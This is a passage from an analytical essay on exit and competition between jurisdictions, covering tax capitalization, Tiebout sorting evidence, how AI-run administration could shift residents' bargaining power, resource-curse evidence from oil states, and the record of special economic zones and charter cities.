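An owner can't escape the tax by selling, since a buyer will take it into account. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a permanent tax of $1,000 a year lowers the price of the house by $20,000. Caplan (2001), in *Standing Tiebout on His Head*, says the owner can either stay and pay the tax or leave and pay it through a lower sale price. This holds even if moving itself costs nothing.

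Adding more jurisdictions does not necessarily stop governments from taxing residents for their own gain. The economists Dennis Epple and Allan Zelenitz showed this in a 1981 model, which Epple and Nechyba explain in *Fiscal Decentralization*. In the model, all households are identical, and governments tax housing purely to enrich themselves. Each government takes the others into account when setting its tax rate. Even as the number of jurisdictions grows toward infinity, governments still charge a positive tax unless the supply of land or housing is perfectly elastic, which means that the slightest fall in what owners receive would make all of it go elsewhere.

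A simplified calculation for one small town among very many gives the reason. Let *P* be the most that a household will pay each year for a house there, beyond the cost of public services. The ruler can't raise *P*, because households can always go to another town. If the ruler takes *t*, the owner of the house receives *P − t*. Suppose that when owners receive 1 percent less, the number of houses eventually falls by *e* percent, as people build less and let old houses decay. The ruler then collects the most money by setting

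*t = P / (1 + e)*

With *P* at 12,000 and a fixed stock of houses, *e* is zero and the ruler takes the whole 12,000. His best tax is 6,000 if *e* is 1, and 2,000 if *e* is 5. The tax approaches zero only as *e* grows without limit. The number of rival towns isn't in the formula, so once there are enough of them to fix *P*, adding another thousand makes no difference.

Evidence from the United States fits this account. In *Housing Supply Elasticity and Rent Extraction by State and Local Governments*, Diamond used hills and water as a limit on building that does not depend on politics. Local governments collected more tax revenue where the terrain restricted housing, and public employees received part of the money through higher pay where the law allowed collective bargaining. *On the Political Economy of Land Value Capitalization* reports lower property values in cities that pay public workers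 significantly more than other cities pay similar workers, as one would expect if owners bear the cost.

By this argument, the engineer is fairly well protected because she rents her apartment. If her government wastes money and charges residents for it, her landlord should end up paying through a lower rent. A colleague who has bought a home there would bear that loss as the owner.

Epple and Nechyba discuss models that provide a respectable argument for private cities. In these models, a developer owns all the land in a town and chooses public services to maximize the land's value. A developer who overcharges residents by $1,000 loses $1,000 in rent and so gains nothing. Competition then works about as well as it can, given the existing boundaries and number of towns. The argument applies to a company that keeps the land and rents it out. If the company sells the plots, the buyers bear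 the cost of any later overcharging, so they need some other protection, such as the fixed fee in Gebel's contract.

Land prices can also encourage governments to invest for the long term. If a town builds a good drainage system, future residents will pay more to live there, so today's owners profit from an investment that mostly benefits people who haven't arrived yet. Nechyba describes work by Hatfield and Rangel in which competition between communities strengthens this effect. The effect helps only where owners have some influence over what the government builds.

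### Evidence that people sort

Tiebout's article attracted little attention at first. Fischel, in *The Tiebout Model at Fifty*, credits Wallace Oates with making it widely known. In 1969 Oates published a study of 53 towns in northeastern New Jersey, most of whose residents could commute to the same jobs in and around New York. He reasoned that if people care about local taxes and schools when they choose a town, they should bid up house prices where taxes are low and schools are good.

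Oates compared median house values in 1960, allowing for differences such as the size and age of the houses, residents' incomes and the distance to Manhattan. A typical house was worth about $1,500 less where the property tax rate was 3 percent rather than 2 percent, and about $1,200 more where annual school spending was $450 per pupil rather than $350. He concluded that buyers take taxes and services into account. Nechyba reports that countless later studies have confirmed that both affect house prices.

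Five years later, Matthew Edel and Elliott Sclar pointed out that the same result counts against the rest of the model. If people pay extra to live in a town with good schools and low taxes, somebody could profit by starting another town like it. In a perfect Tiebout world, people would keep doing this until the premium was gone. Since the premium persists, something prevents them, probably the shortage of land within reach of the same jobs.

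Nechyba thinks both sides were right. House prices show that people compare governments when choosing where to live, but also that the supply of good governments doesn't expand to meet demand.

House prices are still indirect evidence. Banzhaf and Walsh (2008), in *Do People Vote with Their Feet?*, looked at where people went. They covered urban California with 25,166 circles, each half a mile across, and estimated the population and average income in each circle in 1990 and 2000. They added data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a public list of the hazardous chemical emissions that American factories and other facilities report. The first reports became public in 1989, so by 1990 residents had just learned what nearby facilities were releasing.

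The two economists expected people to leave circles near polluters and to enter circles that polluters had left. Circles that had a polluter in 1990 lost 10 to 16 percent of their population over the decade, relative to circles without one. The relative loss was 5 to 9 percent where a new polluter appeared, and the relative gain was 5 to 7 percent where residents' exposure ended. Average household income also grew by about $2,000 to $3,000 less in circles that started the decade with pollution, which suggests that the people who left or chose not to come were richer.

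These percentages count an almost empty circle as much as a crowded one. When Banzhaf and Walsh weighted the circles by population and controlled for other differences, the loss near existing polluters was only about 4 to 5 percent, the gain after a polluter left was about 3 percent, and the effect of a new polluter was too small to distinguish from zero. The weighted figures are a better guide to how many people respond.

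A factory can also create or destroy jobs, which affects how many people live nearby. Banzhaf and Walsh dealt with this by comparing circles within the same school district or zip code, whose residents have access to much the same jobs. That makes the result more convincing but limits what one can infer about rulers, because someone who moves half a mile away from a chemical plant keeps her job, friends and legal status. The changes in air quality in this study also came from factories, so it couldn't show whether governments respond to the people who leave.

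### Evidence that governments improve

*Absurdities of the Tiebout Model*, a blog post, points out that if competition forced every local government to be efficient, the absence of school vouchers would prove that public schools work better than any alternative, and whatever towns do would be beyond criticism. These conclusions are odd, so it is worth checking whether governments perform differently in places with more competition than in places with less.

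Caroline Hoxby studied competition among school districts in an influential 2000 article. Some American metropolitan areas have a single large district, while others have dozens of small ones, and parents can choose among them by moving. Hoxby measured the choice in each area as one minus the sum of the districts' squared shares of enrollment. An area with one district scores 0, two equal districts give a score of 0.5, and ten equal districts give 0.9.

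Simply comparing test scores between areas with many and few districts could mislead, because good schools may affect how many districts there are. Neighboring districts might want to merge with a well-run one. Hoxby therefore looked for a cause of fragmentation unrelated to the quality of schools today, and chose streams. Before modern transport, streams made it harder for children to get to school, so places with more streams may have ended up with more districts. She used the numbers of larger and smaller streams in each area to predict the number of districts, then tested whether areas with more predicted districts had better results. She reported that having more districts raised test scores and lowered spending.

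Rothstein (2005), in *Does Competition Among Public Schools Benefit Students and Taxpayers?*, reanalyzed the test scores and found errors in the data and the computer code. The files placed several Ohio school districts in Raleigh-Durham, North Carolina. The program also matched some students to schools at random, so each run produced a slightly different data set. Over 10,000 runs, the estimated gain in twelfth-grade reading scores from moving from the low end to the high end of the choice scale ranged from 2.17 to 8.15 points.

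Rothstein's more serious objection concerned the larger streams, which Hoxby had counted by hand from printed maps, including those of "a certain width". When he left that count out, the estimated benefit of competition shrank by 45 to 85 percent and was no longer statistically significant. When he replaced it with counts other researchers could reproduce, he also found no significant effect. A direct comparison that didn't use streams gave a more precise estimate, close to zero.

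Hoxby (2005), in *Competition Among Public Schools*, replied that the criticisms were "without merit" and that all the data and code were available to other researchers. Rothstein had complained, among other things, that Hoxby assigned each stream only to the area where it ended. Hoxby answered that 93.5 percent of streams flow only in the metropolitan area where they start, so a different rule could hardly change the results. This answers the complaint well, but it doesn't settle which streams are large, and Rothstein's results depend mainly on that. Competition might still improve schools by an amount too small for these data to detect. Hoxby's original study is weak evidence for a large effect, because so much of its result depends on one person's count of streams on a map.

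Tax rates offer a more direct test, since a government can change them within a year. Swiss municipalities set their own income tax rates, and the border between French and German speakers runs through several cantons, so towns on either side of it share the same cantonal laws. French-speaking voters tend to want more public spending and more redistribution. In *Culture and Taxes* (2019), Beatrix Eugster and Raphaël Parchet found that tax rates don't jump at the language border, even though voters' preferences change abruptly there. The difference in taxes appears only farther from the border. The likely explanation is that a French-speaking town can't tax its residents much more than a German-speaking town ten minutes away without losing taxpayers.

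So competition does restrain governments, at least where moving is that easy. Whether this is an improvement depends on what the governments would have done otherwise. If the French-speaking towns would have wasted the money, their residents are better off. But these governments are elected, and their voters wanted more services, which the nearby competition may have kept them from getting.

Epple and Nechyba describe the theory behind both possibilities. Suppose a well-meaning town taxes businesses to pay for its schools. If it raises the tax, some businesses move next door. The town counts this as a loss, even though the neighboring town gains those businesses. Every town therefore sets a lower tax than the towns would choose together, and the schools get too little money. This doesn't happen if the tax pays for something that benefits the businesses themselves, such as a better road to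 the factory. If rulers are greedy, taxes start out too high, and the same pressure brings them down toward the right level.

Competition can also work without anybody moving. Voters often can't tell whether their mayor is wasteful or good services are simply expensive, but they can look at the taxes in the next town. If their own taxes have risen much faster, they may vote the mayor out. Economists call this yardstick competition. Epple and Nechyba cite American research by Timothy Besley and Anne Case which found that voters do punish such increases and that politicians watch their neighbors' tax rates for that reason. Tiebout had already written in a footnote that a city manager or elected official whose costs were higher than those of similar communities would soon be out of a job, and that the costs of rival towns are a matter of public record.

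For comparisons between towns to hold officials to account, somebody has to be able to dismiss them. Part of the apparent benefit of exit in American and Swiss towns may come from elections in which voters can easily compare their town with others. A hereditary ruler may be embarrassed if his city compares badly with its rivals, but if he isn't, residents without a vote can't remove him.

Defenders of exit can plausibly argue that competition for residents can discipline governments even if most people know little about local taxes and services. In ordinary markets, a minority of careful shoppers keeps prices down for everybody. *Establishing the Micro Foundations of a Macro-Level Theory* applies this idea to local government, using a survey of more than 500 households, and argues that a class of informed movers may be enough. If so, a resident who never reads the budget could benefit from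 the new arrivals who do, but only if the government has to give her the same terms as it gives them.

The evidence that people sort themselves among jurisdictions is much stronger than the evidence that competition improves governments. Almost all of this research concerns short moves within rich democracies, where people can change towns without changing countries.

### Why an efficient government may still lack the right to rule

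Suppose competition worked perfectly. The commuters and retirees live where they want to, neither town overcharges them, and the total surplus is 250,000. It still wouldn't follow that either government has a right to rule.

The surplus depends on what people can pay as well as on what they need. If the retirees were poorer, they might be able to pay at most 2,700 for staffed offices that cost 3,000. They would then lose 300 each in the staffed town and 200 each in the automated one, so under the formula they would go to the automated town, even though they would find its screens just as confusing. Nechyba notes that Tiebout didn't address fairness, and that an efficient system of local governments may still leave disturbing inequalities.

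The model also takes people's preferences as they are. Tiebout mentioned in passing that households want to live among "nice" people, and that they will come closer to getting what they want when they have more communities to choose from. The model treats a family's wish to avoid neighbors of another race the same way as a wish for a beach. A town that attracted exactly the right number of residents by catering to their prejudice would be efficient in Tiebout's sense.

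Even an efficient and fair government needs some connection to the particular people it rules. Suppose Abu Dhabi could process building permits for Chennai at half the present cost and with fewer mistakes. The people of Chennai might be wise to hire it, but they wouldn't yet have a duty to obey it. A follower of Hobbes or Hume can reply that authority belongs to whichever government keeps order in a place, and that Abu Dhabi doesn't keep order in Chennai. On that view, though, an army that seized the city and ran it well would acquire the right to rule it. Some philosophers accept that conclusion, but most people would think the residents could fairly complain that nobody had asked them.

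## How AI changes the bargaining power of residents

A resident's threat to leave protects her only if she can realistically leave and the ruler would lose something if she did. AI could change both conditions, in some ways that help residents and others that hurt them.

### How much a government can take before people leave

Moving cost is everything a person loses by leaving a place, including money, work, family ties, language and legal status. Let *c<sub>i</sub>* be resident *i*'s moving cost, expressed as a yearly sum so that it compares directly with a tax. Suppose two cities have the same wages, prices and services, but one government overcharges the resident by *x<sub>i</sub>* a year. She stays as long as

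*x<sub>i</sub> < c<sub>i</sub>*

So the government can take just under *c<sub>i</sub>* from her without causing her to leave. It can do this by charging a fee or by giving her worse service for the same money, such as a three-week wait for a license.

Suppose a city has a hundred residents. Ninety are young renters, and moving would cost each of them 500. The other ten have children in school or a sick parent nearby, and moving would cost each of them 4,000. If the government has to treat everyone alike, it can take 500 from all hundred residents and raise 50,000 a year, or take 4,000, keep only the ten, and raise 40,000. It earns more by charging 500, so the ninety's ability to leave protects the ten from the higher charge.

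Now suppose AI lets the administration tailor its terms to each person. It charges each of the ninety 500 and each of the ten 4,000, eight times as much, for a total of 85,000. The ninety pay what they paid before, so they have no new reason to leave.

| Residents with a moving cost of 4,000 | Everyone pays 500 | Everyone who stays pays 4,000 | Each pays up to her own moving cost |
|---|---|---|---|
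| 10 of 100 | 50,000 | 40,000 | 85,000 |
| 20 of 100 | 50,000 | 80,000 | 120,000 |

The second row shows that the protection can fail without any AI. When twenty residents find it hard to move, the government does better by charging 4,000 and letting the other eighty leave. At these moving costs, that becomes the better choice once more than one resident in eight finds it hard to move.

The numbers are only an illustration, and no study appears to have measured them for a city with AI-run administration. The closest evidence is about employers. Until 2011, a migrant in the UAE whose contract had ended needed her old employer's written permission before a new one could renew her visa. Naidu, Nyarko and Wang (2014), in *Worker Mobility in a Global Labor Market*, studied what happened when the government dropped that requirement. Migrants already there earned more, and fewer left the country.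 Their employers had apparently been paying them less because they couldn't easily go elsewhere.

New migrants, however, earned less after the reform, and firms wanted fewer of them. A plausible explanation is that firms had offered newcomers better pay because they expected to underpay them later. A city could likewise offer the engineer from Chennai good terms at first and worse ones once she has settled in. The reform also shows that a government partly determines how hard it is for residents to move, through rules such as those on visas.

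### Terms for each resident

An official with paper files could hardly guess how hard it would be for a particular resident to leave. An administration that handles her lease, her children's school places and her business license through one app could make a fairly good estimate. If it concluded that she was unlikely to leave, it could answer her more slowly than a neighbor who might, and she would be less likely to notice this than a special fee.

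There appears to be no documented case of a government using AI to tailor the terms it offers. Governments do this in cruder ways, mostly to attract people and companies that can go elsewhere. Italy, for example, lets wealthy newcomers pay a fixed yearly sum on their foreign income instead of the ordinary tax. An article in Law & Liberty models two cities bidding for a single company. The company ends up where it would have gone anyway, and the winning city collects almost no net tax from it, but neither city dares to stop bidding. If such a city still needs revenue, it has to get it from those who can't threaten to leave.

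AI could also make equal treatment easier to enforce. A system like Abu Dhabi's Machine-Readable Government, which ties each result to a published clause, makes it harder for an official to invent a fee for one person. The greater risk is in matters the clauses leave open, such as waiting times and discretionary exemptions. Outsiders could test for unequal treatment by submitting pairs of applications that are identical except that one comes from a single tenant and the other from a homeowner with three children in local schools. If the homeowner regularly waited longer, that would suggest unequal treatment.

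Rulers who want to attract more people also have a reason for restraint. An engineer who learns that long-term residents pay eight times as much will expect to pay that herself one day, and may ask for a higher salary or stay in Chennai. But this restrains rulers only if she finds out, and tailored terms are harder to see from outside than a tax rate.

### Companies and work that can move

AI can strengthen exit most directly by making work and companies easier to move. Inference Magazine's *AI and Jurisdictional Choice* starts with Delaware, where many American companies are registered although they do business elsewhere. The state gets about a third of its revenue from taxes on them. A company once needed the consent of all its shareholders to leave, but since 2022 a simple majority has been enough. Tesla and SpaceX have since moved their registration to Texas, and Dropbox has moved its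 registration to Nevada.

Delaware responded to companies leaving by changing its corporate law in March 2025 to make it easier for controlling shareholders to protect their deals from lawsuits. This is evidence that departures can discipline a government. But the change benefited the people who decide where a company registers, while small investors who might have wanted to sue lost some protection.

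AI doesn't explain those departures, but the magazine predicts that as AI agents do more of a company's work, more of its "labour" will be able to move between data centers. It expects companies to choose places with cheap electricity, plenty of computing power and light regulation. The article acknowledges that managers, shareholders and access to large markets still tie companies to particular places.

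Governments can respond by acting together. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, expects countries with similar interests to form clubs with common AI rules, partly because companies play different regimes against each other. Lancieri also expects national rivalries to hinder such cooperation. Common rules would weaken a company's threat to leave, but they would give residents fewer kinds of government to choose from.

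Bargaining power also depends on who can move. If AI translation and remote work let the engineer keep her clients wherever she lives, moving becomes easier for her and her threat to leave becomes stronger. If her employer moves its AI agents to another country and no longer needs her, the company gains bargaining power and she loses some.

### Rulers who need residents less

So far the government has lost only the overcharge when someone leaves. Usually it also loses the benefit of her work. Suppose each resident's work brings the ruler a further *w* a year, for instance through the profits of companies he owns. In the city where twenty of the hundred residents find it hard to move, the ruler now compares

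*100 × (500 + w)* with *20 × (4,000 + w)*

Suppose a ruler has 100 residents and gains 400 from each one's work, on top of what he charges them. Residents stay as long as the charge is no more than their cost of moving, which is 500 for eighty of them and 4,000 for the other twenty. Charging 500 keeps everyone and brings him 90,000, while charging 4,000 keeps only twenty and brings him 88,000, so he charges 500. If AI then takes over much of the work and his gain from each resident's work falls to 100, the totals become 60,000 and 82,000. He raises the charge to 4,000 and lets eighty people leave. Nobody's moving cost has changed, but the eighty's threat to leave no longer protects the twenty who stay.

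Drago and Laine (2025) argue in *The Intelligence Curse* that powerful organizations care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits and can threaten the organization's hold on power, by voting or otherwise. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, states and companies have less reason to pay for schools, hospitals or salaries. They call this loss of incentive the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" that many economists see in countries with a lot of oil or minerals. A state that lives mainly on income from these resources instead of its citizens' taxes is called a rentier state.

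Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5 percent of the average OECD country's revenue, while oil provides about 30 percent of Norway's revenue and 75 percent of Saudi Arabia's. They say that if other countries' budgets start to depend as heavily on AI companies, the curse is taking hold. This would show how much a government depends on its residents, but not how it treats them. Norway, for example, treats its residents very well, which the essays attribute to the democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. Drago and Laine also accept that an incentive doesn't make an outcome certain.

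They add in a footnote that states admit immigrants mainly because their work brings large economic benefits. If AI does that work, Abu Dhabi may no longer care whether the engineer leaves, and there may be no other city that wants her.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues more broadly that people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any AI system seizing power. Kulveit and colleagues say that states need people to serve as soldiers, police and officials as well as to pay taxes. Even a dictator depends on staff who could refuse an order. AI-run administration directly reduces that dependence by replacing staff, such as licensing officials, who could resign in protest.

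The state could tax AI profits and pay everyone an income as a remedy, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that people would then depend on the state for their living while the state no longer depended on them. Such an income could also weaken exit if the payments stopped when someone emigrated, because leaving would cost people the money they live on.

These arguments are about incentives, and nobody has yet observed a state that can do without its people's work. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply to Kulveit and colleagues, agrees that states would lose a reason to serve citizens but doubts that all humans would lose power, because political leaders and the heads of AI companies would probably keep theirs. That is an important objection to the larger thesis, but it doesn't suggest that other residents would keep their power. *Why do we need social singularity* (2026) criticizes such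 scenarios for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while human institutions gradually weaken.

### Whether AI would make governments rich

A ruler can stop depending on residents' taxes only if AI gives him other income. *AI and the Economy* (2026) describes how income from AI might benefit everyone. AI makes the economy more productive, so tax revenue grows without higher rates, and the government spends it on roads and other public goods, which raise productivity again. But this assumes the government will spend the money on its residents, which Drago and Laine doubt.

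Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, doubt that automation will bring in enough tax revenue to pay for the public services people want. They modeled the 27 EU countries, which tax wages more heavily than income from capital. In their main scenario, automation raises output by 12 percent, but a larger share of income goes to owners of capital. The budget deficit, before interest payments, grows by nearly one percent of the economy if public services keep up with demand, and shrinks by 1.5 percent if the government holds services at their present level. The budget is worse off if foreigners own the capital, because income that leaves the country escapes the consumption tax and may escape the capital tax too.

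The model also gives a reason to doubt that European governments will soon stop needing workers. Wages rise in its main version, so a government that drove workers away would lose valuable taxpayers. The result could differ if AI replaced most human work, which is the case Drago and Laine worry about.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) considers a country, modelled on Britain, that buys its AI from abroad. Taxes there make up about a third of the cost of employing someone. When an AI agent takes over a job, much of the value becomes profit, which governments tax far less, and the owner may live in another country. So a government could lose its taxpayers without gaining a new source of income like oil. Countries where AI companies are based, and rulers who own shares in them, are more likely to become rentiers.

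### What happened in countries with oil

Oil states provide the best available evidence on how rulers behave when they don't need their people's taxes. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from oil and other resources, and neither had changed autocrats since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and most people remained very poor.

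Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, attribute the difference to rulers' fear. Oman's rulers faced an organized mass movement in the 1960s and 1970s and used oil money to win over the population. Eibl and Hertog also found that, among oil states worldwide, secondary school enrollment was 15 percentage points higher in the fifteen years after a movement threatened to take over the central government than in states without such a threat. Separatist movements had no such effect, probably because rulers can't easily buy off people who want their own country.

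This weakens the discipline argument. The rulers became generous because people might overthrow them, and the study gives no reason to think they would have done the same for people who might emigrate. If AI also makes it easier to watch and suppress opponents, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a future ruler may not need to be as generous as Oman's rulers were. That last point is an inference, because the study covers a period before such systems existed.

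Researchers disagree about whether oil also prevents democracy. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed individual countries over time and found no sign that dependence on oil or minerals undermined democracy. Earlier studies had mostly compared one country with another, and countries may differ in many ways besides their resources. Andersen and Ross replied that oil did become an obstacle to democracy after the 1970s, when many governments took over profits that had gone to foreign oil companies. If they are right, an AI boom will free a ruler from depending on his people only if he gets a large share of the profits.

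*Oil, Democracy, and Context* (Ahmadov 2013) combined the results of many studies and found a negative link between oil and democracy that varied considerably between regions. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross 2018) says that most published studies support some form of the curse but that scholars still disagree about how it works. So oil revenue seems to make bad government more likely, but clearly not inevitable.

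Colombia provides a more precise test because its municipalities share the same national laws. Martínez (2016), in *Sources of Revenue and Government Performance*, compared two sources of local income. Local public services improved more when officials updated property values and people's taxes rose than when a municipality received more oil royalties. Martínez suggests that voters pay less attention to money that didn't come from them. Brigitte Castaneda studied a legal change that redistributed the royalties and found that municipalities collected less tax when they gained royalties and more when they lost them.

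Colombian mayors answer to voters, so these results are mainly about voice. They still suggest that a government's source of income affects how it behaves, even when the residents and their moving costs stay the same. In the United States, Diamond found that where local governments can more easily overcharge residents, citizens pass laws that limit the power of elected officials, which residents without a vote can't do.

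### Administration that any city can buy

AI may help residents by making good administration cheap to copy. Suppose fast permits in Abu Dhabi are worth 1,000 a year more to an engineer than the slow ones in an imaginary rival city, and moving would cost her 500. Abu Dhabi can then overcharge her by almost 1,500 before she leaves. If the rival city buys the same system, that limit falls to 500, so she benefits from the competition even if she never moves.

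Governments already copy each other's software. Finland's agencies, for example, exchange data through a system that Estonia developed. But governments may not be able to copy everything that makes an administration good. A city that buys a program that checks license applications in a minute doesn't also get judges who are willing to rule against the mayor. Easy copying also reduces the reward for improvement, because a city that spends years on a better system may keep its advantage for only a few months. It can recover some of the cost by selling the system, as Abu Dhabi hopes to do.

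If many cities buy AI systems from the same few suppliers, the engineer may have less reason to prefer one city over another, even if she has more to choose from. Suppose ten cities use the same AI model to screen business licenses, and it wrongly treats a gap in her employment history as a sign of fraud. She could move to any of the other nine and get the same refusal. This is less likely where the model only applies rules that each city wrote. Suppliers also adapt their products, as OpenAI is doing for the UAE's speech restrictions. Researchers could measure the problem by submitting the same thousand applications to several governments' systems and counting how many are rejected by all of them.

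Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a more extreme possibility, in which a few companies in the United States and China supply much of the world's cognitive work and could punish a country by cutting it off, much as workers pressure a government with a national strike. He presents this as unlikely but very harmful, and notes that it depends on how cheaply competitors can catch up with the best models.

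A supplier could gain bargaining power long before that. If a city would have to spend 10 million a year to move its licensing to another company's system, its current supplier can overcharge it by almost that much.

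## What special economic zones and charter cities have achieved

A government that wants to compete for companies or people can change the rules in one place, rather than across the whole country, and see who comes. By 2019 governments had set up more than 7,000 special economic zones in 145 countries, according to VoxDev's *How Special Economic Zones promote household wealth in Africa* (2025), so there is far more evidence about zones than about private cities.

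### What a zone changes

A special economic zone is an area inside a country with its own tax, customs or business rules. Suppose a shirt factory imports cloth worth 100,000 into a country with a 20 percent import duty. Outside the zone, it pays 20,000 in duty before production starts. Inside, it usually pays no duty if it exports the shirts, and it may pay no tax on its profits for some years. Frick, Rodríguez-Pose and Wong (2019), in *Towards economically dynamic Special Economic Zones in emerging countries*, list other common benefits, such as subsidized electricity, exemptions from national labor rules, and a "one-stop shop" that handles a company's dealings with the government.

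The host state normally keeps all other powers. Its police and criminal courts deal with theft, its immigration officers decide who may stay, and its constitution still applies. A few zones have their own commercial courts, but these settle contract disputes and can't protect a worker from deportation.

### Who decided on Shenzhen and Dubai's financial center

Shenzhen, in southern China, is the most famous success. In the late 1970s, tens of thousands of people were fleeing from the surrounding province to Hong Kong, then a British colony with much higher wages. In *Deng Xiaoping and the Transformation of China*, the historian Ezra Vogel (2011) writes that Deng regarded the escapes as a failure of policy that soldiers couldn't fix. The province's leaders asked for permission to experiment, and in 1980 Shenzhen became one of China's first special economic zones. Its officials could admit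 foreign companies and let them hire workers on contracts. The area had roughly 300,000 people at the time and 17.6 million in the 2020 census.

This is good evidence for the discipline argument, because people left and their rulers changed course. But the people who left, often at the risk of their lives, had no part in deciding what came next. Party leaders decided that, and could have reversed their decision. Nor did the people who later moved to Shenzhen automatically become full members of the city. In 2020 about two thirds of them still lacked local household registration, which affects access to public schools and other services.

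The Dubai International Financial Centre changed much more of the law. In 2004 the UAE amended its constitution and exempted financial free zones from federal civil and commercial law. Companies in this small district of Dubai follow rules based on English common law, and the zone's own courts have employed judges from England, Singapore and Australia. Federal criminal law still applies. By the end of 2024, the center had almost 7,000 active companies and about 46,000 workers, most of whom presumably live outside the zone under ordinary Dubai law.

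Dubai's rulers created this system and can change it. Shortly before the center opened, they dismissed its two most senior foreign regulators after a dispute over the regulator's independence. In 2021 the ruler abolished the center's arbitration institute by decree and moved its work to another body, although companies had named the old one in their contracts. The center kept growing after both events. The ruler has probably left the courts alone because companies would leave if he didn't, but the companies have no power to overrule him and depend on his wanting them to stay.

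### Romer's guarantor and what replaced it

Investors don't trust the governments of many poor countries to keep their promises. In 2009 Paul Romer proposed charter cities as a remedy. A charter city is a new city that the host state allows to have its own laws and institutions, often under an outside or private administrator. Romer's model was Hong Kong, where millions of Chinese people had chosen to live under British administration.

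In his version, the host country sets aside an empty piece of land big enough for a city and adopts a charter with the basic rules. A second country with a good reputation, the guarantor, promises to uphold the charter and may supply judges or administrators. People can then move there if they like the rules. One of his examples was a city at Guantánamo Bay in Cuba under Canadian administration. The residents might not vote at first, but the administrators would answer to a government that Canadian voters could dismiss.

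The empty land matters to the consent argument because, if nobody lives there when the charter takes effect, the first residents all chose to come.

No country has become the guarantor of such a city. A guarantor would take the blame for whatever went wrong, and many people would see it as a colonial power. Private-city proposals such as Gebel's therefore replace the guarantor with contracts and outside arbitration. Foreign investors may also be able to claim damages under a treaty if the host state breaks its promises, as the company behind Próspera in Honduras has tried to do.

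This substitution protects investors but not residents who have no investment. An arbitration panel can order a state to pay an investor, but it can't keep the city's laws in force. Suppose a nurse moves to a private city for its courts and rents an apartment there. If the host state repeals the charter, the investors may get some money back. The nurse has no investment to claim for, and she is again subject to the courts she moved to avoid.

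### How much zones add to growth

Shenzhen is a poor guide to how the next zone will perform, because it is next to Hong Kong and might have grown quickly under any policy that allowed trade. Wang (2013), in *The economic impact of Special Economic Zones*, partly addressed this problem by comparing Chinese municipalities that created a zone early with those that created one later. Suppose one city opened a zone in 1984 and another in 1992. Until 1992, the second city gives a rough idea of what would have happened in the first without a zone. If foreign investment tripled in the first city and doubled in the second over that period, only the difference counts as the zone's effect.

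In a later summary of this research, *Do Place-Based Policies Work*, Wang (2019) estimates that the zones raised foreign direct investment per person by an average of 112 percent. Zones in adjacent municipalities took away 33 percent. Wages rose by more than the local cost of living. Wang concludes that the zones created more investment than they diverted.

That conclusion depends on how many neighbors lose investment. Suppose a country has five cities that each attract 100 a year in foreign investment, and one of them opens a zone and gains 112. If one neighbor loses 33, the country's total investment rises by 79. If the other four cities all border the zone and each loses 33, they lose 132 together, and the country's total falls by 20.

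The comparison also assumes that cities that got zones early and those that got them late would otherwise have developed alike. Wang reports that the early ones had better roads, ports and airports, so some of the apparent benefit of a zone may come from this infrastructure. Later zones brought smaller benefits and distorted companies' choice of location more.

Lu, Wang and Zhu (2019), in *Place-Based Policies, Creation, and Agglomeration Economies*, examined much smaller areas, which makes it easier to find a fair comparison. They followed Chinese zones established between 2005 and 2008. After two years, villages in these zones had 35 percent more employment and 49 percent more output than comparable villages outside, but wages were only 2.9 percent higher. Most of the growth came from new companies, and Wang cautions that some of those might have opened elsewhere without the zones.

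China could be unusual, so Frick and colleagues looked at 346 zones in 22 countries, nearly all of them emerging economies. Few zones publish reliable figures on jobs or output, so they used satellite measurements of light at night. In the median zone, light grew by only 2.8 percent between 2007 and 2012. Unlike Shenzhen, the average zone grew at about the same pace as the country around it, and only 65 zones grew considerably faster. A satellite can't detect that a factory has switched from shirts to medical equipment, so the method probably misses some progress in older zones.

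Some of Frick and colleagues' other results count against the idea that good administration attracts business. Zones with private operators grew no faster than public ones. A one-stop shop made no clear difference either, although they note that some of these offices may exist only on paper. National measures of the rule of law didn't predict growth. Zones did better when they were large, in poorer regions, and close to the country's largest city. These are correlations, but they suggest that most companies came for cheap labor and access to markets.

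Indonesia's government deliberately chose poor districts far from Jakarta for its KAPET program, which offered companies tax cuts from 1998. Rothenberg, Wang and Chari (2023), in *When Regional Policies Fail*, compared these districts with others outside Java and Bali, giving more weight to those most similar to the KAPET districts. Manufacturers in the KAPET districts paid about 50 percent less in several taxes, but their output, productivity and use of labor didn't measurably improve. Using a model of the whole economy, the researchers estimated that the program mostly moved activity from one place to another and raised national output by 0.01 percent.

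The program's sites were poor, and it started during the Asian financial crisis. By 2003, only six zones had set up clear tax incentives. In the published version of their study, Rothenberg, Wang and Chari (2025) conclude that the incentives would have done more good if combined with other local improvements.

Published studies may also overstate the benefits of zones, because researchers and journals tend to prefer positive results. Limosani, Millemaci and colleagues (2025), in *Do Special Economic Zones Boost Employment*, collected 851 estimates from 33 studies. On average, zones appeared to raise employment by 24 percent, but the least precise studies tended to report the largest gains. When they corrected for this pattern, the average fell close to zero. Differences between countries and methods could also explain part of the pattern. When they allowed for these differences and focused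 on the methods they trusted most, they estimated a gain of about 10 percent in developing countries and no clear gain in rich ones.

Even 10 percent is an average across zones with very unequal results. Vietnam had 64 industrial zones in 2000 and almost 450 by 2023. In research presented in April, McCaig (2026) compared wards that got a zone with nearby wards that didn't. The full paper, *The Uneven Impact of Industrial Zones on Formal Job Creation in Vietnam* (McCaig, McMillan and colleagues, 2026), estimates that a new zone adds 2,000 formal jobs within seven years. But a handful of zones, mostly near major trade hubs, produced nearly all the gains.

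Vietnam also provides a test of whether competition for investors improves government for everybody. *The Role of Special Economic Zones in Shaping Viet Nam's Local Business Environment* (Nilsson Hakkala, 2026) covers Vietnam's 63 provinces from 2006 to 2020. Where zones covered more of a province, the number of foreign-invested companies grew, as did employment and revenues. Domestic private companies declined in number and revenue. Access to land and transparency in policy-making got worse, and companies faced more "informal charges", which usually means bribes.

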